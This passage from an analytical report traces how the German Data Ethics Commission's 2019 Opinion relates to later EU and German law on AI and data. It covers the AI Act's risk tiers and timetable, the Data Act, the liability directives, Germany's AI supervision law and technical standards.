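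The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, and legislators added one during negotiations. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Their providers must test the models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack.

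Computing power is a poor guide to whether a particular use is dangerous. A small model that rejects job applicants can do more harm than a huge one that writes poems. The threshold still makes sense, because a fault in a very capable model can spread to thousands of applications, whose developers may be unable to find or repair it. The Data Ethics Commission recognised harm to society as a whole, but its pyramid had no separate category for a component with so many possible uses.

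### How much influence the pyramid had

Officials in Brussels knew about the pyramid. The White Paper and the impact assessment both mention it, and the study for the digital department describes it in detail. Members of the Data Ethics Commission could also make their views heard in Brussels. Schneider and Wendehorst commented on the European Commission's plans in *Response to the public consultation on the White Paper*, and Paul Nemitz, another member, worked in the European Commission's justice department. But neither the White Paper nor the impact assessment credits the Opinion as the source of any category or rule in the proposal.

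The order of events also suggests that the European Commission did not simply copy the pyramid. It knew about the five levels in February 2020 and still proposed two groups. It moved to a more graded scheme only after a consultation that drew more than 1,200 contributions. If the Opinion contributed to this change, it most plausibly did so through the German government's response, but that was one of many contributions.

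Other sources explain much of the Act at least as well:

- **Product safety law.** Since 1985, EU laws on many products have set general requirements and left technical details to standards. A common framework from 2008 added rules on conformity assessment and market surveillance, and it now shapes the law in more than 20 sectors. Medical devices even have four risk classes. The Act's reliance on self-assessment clearly comes from this tradition, not from the Opinion's ideas about licensing.
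- **The GDPR.** It already required an impact assessment for data processing that poses a high risk to people's rights. It also showed that one EU law could protect fundamental rights across all sectors.
- **The High-Level Expert Group on AI.** The European Commission appointed this group of 52 experts in June 2018, a month before the German government appointed the Data Ethics Commission. In June 2019, four months before the Opinion, the group recommended distinguishing several classes of risk and regulating more strictly as the impact or probability of harm increased. The European Commission also drew on the group's ethics guidelines for the White Paper's list of high-risk requirements.

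The European Commission traced its preparatory work back to the expert group, which Gstrein also names as the most prominent influence on the preparations. Graded schemes also existed outside Europe. Renda and colleagues describe a Canadian directive, which they date to 2018, sorting automated government decisions into four levels. At the highest level, the effects are often irreversible, and a human must make the final decision.

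The Opinion came before the EU AI Act and proposed something similar. It probably strengthened the case for more than two risk levels, especially through the German government. However, the available documents do not show that it was the model for the Act, and the expert group is more likely to have brought graded regulation into the European Commission's work.

### The Act's timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Institut für Europäische Politik, *The AI Act in Germany*, 2026), but its rules apply in stages. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for providers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the 2024 text, the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027.

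On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing these dates as part of a package to simplify digital law (examined in a Weizenbaum Institute policy paper). Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start only once standards and other compliance aids were ready, but no later than December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for products. The Parliament and the member states had to approve any change, so a lender's deadline depends on the amended text, not the proposal.

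Article 6 also gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines on classification, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. These examples matter most for providers that want to use the exception for narrow procedural tasks. A program that only sorts job applications by date is an easy case, but one that also highlights promising candidates may influence who gets an interview.

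## What became of the other recommendations

Most of the Opinion's 75 recommendations do not depend on the five levels. They deal with who may use data, who is liable for damage, which authorities check the systems and who writes the technical standards. Six months after the commission delivered the Opinion, the consumer federation vzbv reviewed the progress Germany and the EU had made on some of the recommendations.

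### The consumer federation's scorecard

vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020), dated 29 April, graded ten items on a five-point scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". None received either of the top two grades. The last column of the table adds the main law that has since dealt with each item.

| Recommendation | Grade in April 2020 | Later law |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter rules for profiling and scoring | Barely | AI Act, for high-risk uses |
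| Anonymisation standards, ban on reversing anonymisation | Barely | Ban for health data in an EU regulation of 2025 |
| Support and rules for data trusts | Barely | Data Governance Act |
| Easier data portability | Partly | Data Act, for connected products |
| Risk-adapted regulation | Barely | AI Act |
| Labelling of algorithmic systems | Barely | AI Act, for some systems |
| Individual explanation of decisions | Not | AI Act, Article 86 |
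| Published risk assessment | Not | AI Act, Article 27, mostly without publication |
| Documentation and logging | Partly | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
| National competence centre | Not | German law of 2026 |

The federation concluded that the German government and the European Commission were falling well short of the Opinion, and suspected strong pressure from business. It thought companies were misjudging their own interests, because people distrust algorithmic systems mainly when outsiders cannot check whether those systems comply with the law.

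The vzbv was not a neutral judge, because its director, Klaus Müller, had sat on the Data Ethics Commission and it chose recommendations that matter to consumers. It also graded so early that, for most of the European items, it could assess only the plans in the White Paper and a data strategy. It graded risk-adapted regulation "barely" implemented because of the White Paper's narrow two-group design, which the European Commission abandoned a year later. The grade for data trusts is hard to follow, since the vzbv called the recommendation "barely implemented" but recorded in the same entry that work had not begun.

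A court has changed the rules on scoring at least as much as legislators have. In a December 2023 case about Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that a bureau itself makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if lenders draw strongly on its score when deciding on a contract. A bank therefore can't always avoid the article by having an employee sign the refusal. The article's prohibition, which the Data Ethics Commission had wanted to replace with graded rules, is still in force.

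### Data: a share in control, but no ownership

In recommendations 5 and 27, the Data Ethics Commission rejected any exclusive right in data, including a "data producer right", arguing that such a right would solve no existing problem and create new ones. A modern tractor, for example, records where it drives, how much fuel it burns and how its parts wear. The manufacturer built the sensors and usually stores the data, but the data exists only because the farmer drives the tractor. The Commission advised against settling such cases by declaring either of them the owner.

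It proposed that people and companies who help generate data should have certain rights against whoever controls them. They might demand access, a correction or an end to a particular use, and under very narrow conditions a share of the profits. How far each right goes would depend on five factors:

- how much the person contributed to generating the data
- how strong her interest in the right is
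- how strong the opposing interests are
- what the general public needs
- how much power each side has

For data within supply chains, the commission suggested only "cautious adaptations" of the law in recommendation 29. It wanted the German Civil Code to make clear that the party controlling the data normally has to negotiate about fair access. Possible later steps were access rights for individual sectors and bans on certain contract terms between businesses. In recommendation 34, it asked for a full impact assessment before any statutory right of access was introduced.

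The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, creates no ownership right either. The user of a connected product, whether a farmer or the owner of a smart fridge, can demand the data it generates and have them sent to someone else, such as an independent repair shop. Manufacturers may use non-personal data from the product only by agreement with the user. Unfair data terms that one business imposes on another are not binding.

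Legislators shared the Data Ethics Commission's view of what rights in data should look like but were less cautious about introducing them. The Data Act gives the farmer a right to the data, not just to negotiations about it, and covers nearly all connected products at once, although the members had wanted to proceed sector by sector. The members had also called it premature to extend data portability to real-time transfer, which the Act requires for connected products where technically feasible.

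The Opinion probably did not turn the EU against data ownership. The European Commission had floated a data producer's right in 2017, but legal scholars criticised it heavily, and the proposal was dropped before the Data Ethics Commission first met. The Opinion's idea of rights for everyone who helps generate data is easier to link to EU law. Christiane Wendehorst, one of the Data Ethics Commission's two spokespersons, also drafted a set of principles for the data economy with the American law professor Neil Cohen. The principles, which the European and American law institutes adopted in 2021, include a detailed scheme of rights in "co-generated" data. The Data Act's recitals likewise start from the observation that at least two parties, the manufacturer and the user, generate the data. Her work therefore plausibly influenced the Act, though that influence cannot be credited to the Opinion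 alone.

Recommendation 21 dealt with data trusts, services that manage data or consent on people's behalf. The members saw great potential in them and wanted public money for research. They also saw a danger that a trust might pretend to serve its users while pursuing its own profit, and asked for EU rules against this.

The Data Governance Act of 2022 contains such rules. A company that arranges data sharing between others must notify an authority and run the service through a separate legal entity, and it may not use the data for its own purposes. If it helps individuals exercise their rights, it must act in their best interest. Germany had already passed a narrower law in 2021 for services that manage people's cookie choices. These services can gain official recognition only if they have no economic interest in whether users consent.

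The Data Ethics Commission got most of the protection it had asked for, but this does not create a market for data trusts. A trust that may not profit from the data needs another source of income, and few people will pay someone to manage their consents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the rules into the Data Act and making registration voluntary.

Germany's federal regulator for energy, telecommunications, post and railways, the Bundesnetzagentur, became responsible for enforcing the Data Act only at the end of May 2026, more than eight months after the rules began to apply (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

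### Liability: the bank and its software

Recommendation 73 rejected the idea of making highly autonomous systems legal persons that would pay for the damage they cause. The European Parliament had raised the possibility of such "electronic persons" in 2017. The Data Ethics Commission considered the idea ethically indefensible if it rested on a supposed equivalence of humans and machines, and thought that merely creating a new type of company would solve none of the real problems. A machine has no money unless someone gives it some, so its makers could use its legal personhood to limit what they owe. No EU law has adopted the idea.

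Recommendation 74 instead proposes treating the use of an autonomous system like the use of an employee. In the members' example, a bank that uses such a system to check customers' creditworthiness should be liable to them at least to the same extent as if an employee had done the work. Section 278 of the German Civil Code already makes a party liable for the faults of people it employs to meet its obligations. If an employee carelessly confuses an applicant with a debtor of the same name, and she loses the house she had arranged to buy, the employee's carelessness counts as the bank's own. If software makes the same mistake, nobody has been careless in the ordinary sense, and she may have to prove that someone at the bank chose or supervised the software badly.

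The EU has not adopted this rule. But in November 2019, a month after the Opinion, an expert group set up by the European Commission published a report on liability for AI whose key finding on operators uses nearly the same words as recommendation 74. Like the Data Ethics Commission, the group saw no need to give machines legal personality. Wendehorst belonged to both bodies. Either text may have influenced the other, and the Opinion itself refers to liability concepts "currently being developed at European level".

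The members had more success with recommendation 75, in which they judged it highly likely that the Product Liability Directive of 1985 would need changing. That directive made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive of October 2024 treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, for instance through an update or the system's continued learning. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove their case, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The directive also ties liability to safety law, as the members had suggested, because a court can presume a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements.

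Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date. It will help someone injured by a faulty robot but not the loan applicant, because it compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not for purely financial loss or discrimination.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped her more. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. Even this directive would not have made the bank liable for its software as if it were an employee, but it would have made carelessness easier to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would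 withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Liability for losses like hers still depends on national law.

### Supervision: existing authorities and a competence centre

In Recommendation 55, the Data Ethics Commission gave the main role to the authorities that already know each sector, provided they had enough money, staff and technology. It did not want a single algorithm authority. Recommendation 56 added a national centre of competence to help the sector authorities with technical and regulatory expertise.

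Germany's law implementing the AI Act, known as the KI-MIG, closely matches this structure. The government's bill, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundestag, 2026), leaves AI in regulated products to the authorities that already supervise those products. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated business, and the media authorities of the federal states supervise AI in journalism. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises the rest, including much of the AI used in education and in managing workers.

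The same agency houses a Coordination and Competence Centre, which coordinates the other authorities' work, gives them expert help with complex decisions on request and tries to ensure that they interpret the law in the same way. Without coordination, two authorities could, for example, apply different standards to very similar credit-scoring software. BaFin supervises a bank's own scoring model, but credit bureaus are not on the bill's list of companies under BaFin, so the Bundesnetzagentur would probably supervise a bureau as the maker of its scoring system.

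The law took effect on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), almost a year after the AI Act's deadline for naming national authorities. The competence centre, which the vzbv had marked "not implemented", is now part of the Bundesnetzagentur. The agency's president, Klaus Müller, was the vzbv's director before he joined the agency in 2022.

The resemblance to the Opinion is close, but much of it has other explanations. The AI Act makes existing product authorities and financial supervisors the normal choice, and the government's bill rejected a single central authority for all AI mainly because it would have taken too long to set up. The Act does not require a competence centre, so that is the part most plausibly derived from the Opinion. Yet the bill does not mention the Data Ethics Commission in discussing its aims and the alternatives. It states that no submission from an interest group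 substantially determined its content, but this is little evidence about the influence of an expert body that the government itself had appointed. Any government with dozens of responsible authorities and few AI specialists might have reached the same solution.

The centre is also smaller than its title suggests. The Bundestag bill estimated 43 new posts for all of the Bundesnetzagentur's AI work, but only 6,400 working hours a year for the centre, or about four full-time employees. It acknowledged that in-house staff often lack expertise in particular fields of AI and planned for outside experts to help. The centre deals only with AI as the Act defines it, whereas the members had wanted help with every kind of algorithmic system.

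Parliament widened the centre's tasks. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the centre must also offer training and recommendations for testing, and it can set up a joint AI committee of federal and state authorities. In committee, the governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the amended bill, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. The government has to evaluate the structure after 18 months and again after three years. In the second evaluation, it must ask the authorities whether they have enough money and staff. The Data Ethics Commission had made sufficient money and staff a condition for relying on these authorities.

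Two less prominent provisions also relate to the Opinion. Authorities may inspect and test AI systems remotely through programming interfaces. This is closer than anything in the AI Act to the live interface that the members had considered for Level 4, but it is meant for individual checks rather than constant monitoring. A bank also risks a fine of up to €50,000 if it refuses an applicant the explanation she can demand under Article 86. That is a small sum for a large bank, but the AI Act itself sets no fine for this breach.

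The law is weakest on the state's own use of algorithms, where the Data Ethics Commission wanted the most care. Authorities cannot fine public bodies. If the Bundesnetzagentur believes a federal tax authority is breaking the AI Act, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before using its powers. If they do not agree in time, the ministry takes over the case and so supervises its own administration. The government wanted to protect tax secrecy and the constitutional division of powers over taxation, but neither obviously requires the ministry to make the final decision.

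Each of the 16 federal states chooses the authorities that supervise its public bodies. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom's management welcomed the law and called the Bundesnetzagentur's central role pragmatic, but warned of a patchwork if the states take different approaches. A welfare office in one state might then have to meet stricter demands than an office using the same software in another.

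### Technical standards

In Recommendation 63, the commission called technical standards a useful middle way between state regulation and purely private self-regulation, and asked the government to help develop them. In Recommendation 57, it supported standards for tests and audits. Without such standards, an inspector can't easily say whether a system has passed.

Wolfgang Wahlster, a member of the Data Ethics Commission, was already leading work on a German roadmap for AI standards. The vzbv welcomed the project in its scorecard because the roadmap was also to cover how companies document their data and log what their programs do. The first edition appeared in November 2020. One of its five main recommendations was a practical initial check of an AI system's criticality, meant to show quickly whether the system could endanger people's rights or safety.

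The term and the basic idea match the pyramid, and Wahlster's role indicates that this is not a coincidence. A roadmap only lists the standards that experts should write, so it could adopt a method for assessing potential harm but not the pyramid's licences and bans, which need a legislature. By the second edition, in December 2022, the AI Act proposal had introduced its own risk categories.

Standards have since become more important than the members' cautious wording suggested. If a provider follows the European standards written for the AI Act, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements. Since most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, the standards will often determine in practice what "accurate" or "sufficiently tested" means. Setting them also involves value judgments, such as how much higher a scoring system's error rate may be for a small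 minority than for everyone else. Companies can usually afford to send more people to standards committees than consumer groups can. The KI-MIG gives the Bundesnetzagentur the task of taking part in German and international standards bodies. This fits recommendation 63 well, but the agency has so few posts that it will have to choose its committees carefully.

### De-anonymisation, the Accountability Code and the contact person

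Some of the Opinion's more unusual proposals survive only in altered or partial form. In Recommendation 20, the Commission called for a ban, backed by criminal penalties, on turning anonymous data back into data about identifiable people. It had good reason to, because data that are safely anonymous today may not be in ten years, when someone can combine them with other records or use better software. By then, hundreds of companies may hold copies. A researcher who wants to warn the public that a data set is badly anonymised might have to break the ban to prove it, which is presumably why the Commission allowed for narrowly defined exceptions.

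In 2020 the vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, complained that the German data strategy did not commit to a ban on re-identification. The EU has since adopted such a ban, but only for health data. Its 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space forbids researchers and companies that receive health data under it from re-identifying patients, and authorities can impose heavy fines. The ban covers some of the most sensitive data, but not, for example, a mobile phone company's location records.

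Recommendation 59 proposed an Algorithmic Accountability Code. An independent commission with equal representation of the interests involved would write it, and the law might oblige operators to declare whether they follow it. This is the "comply or explain" model used in German company law, where listed companies must disclose and justify departures from a code of good management.

The AI Act provides for codes of conduct for systems below the high-risk level, and the competence centre is supposed to make it easier to draw them up. These codes are voluntary, and companies that ignore them don't have to explain why. The rules for general-purpose models are closer to the proposal. Providers must either follow an approved code of practice or show the European Commission that they meet their duties in another adequate way. But these rules apply to the developers of large models, not to the banks,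 employers and public offices that the Data Ethics Commission's members mainly had in mind.

Those organisations were also supposed to appoint a contact person for critical algorithmic systems, much as many companies must appoint a data protection officer. Recommendation 61 would have required this person to cooperate with the authorities. The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to competent staff, but it doesn't require them to appoint a contact person for the authorities.
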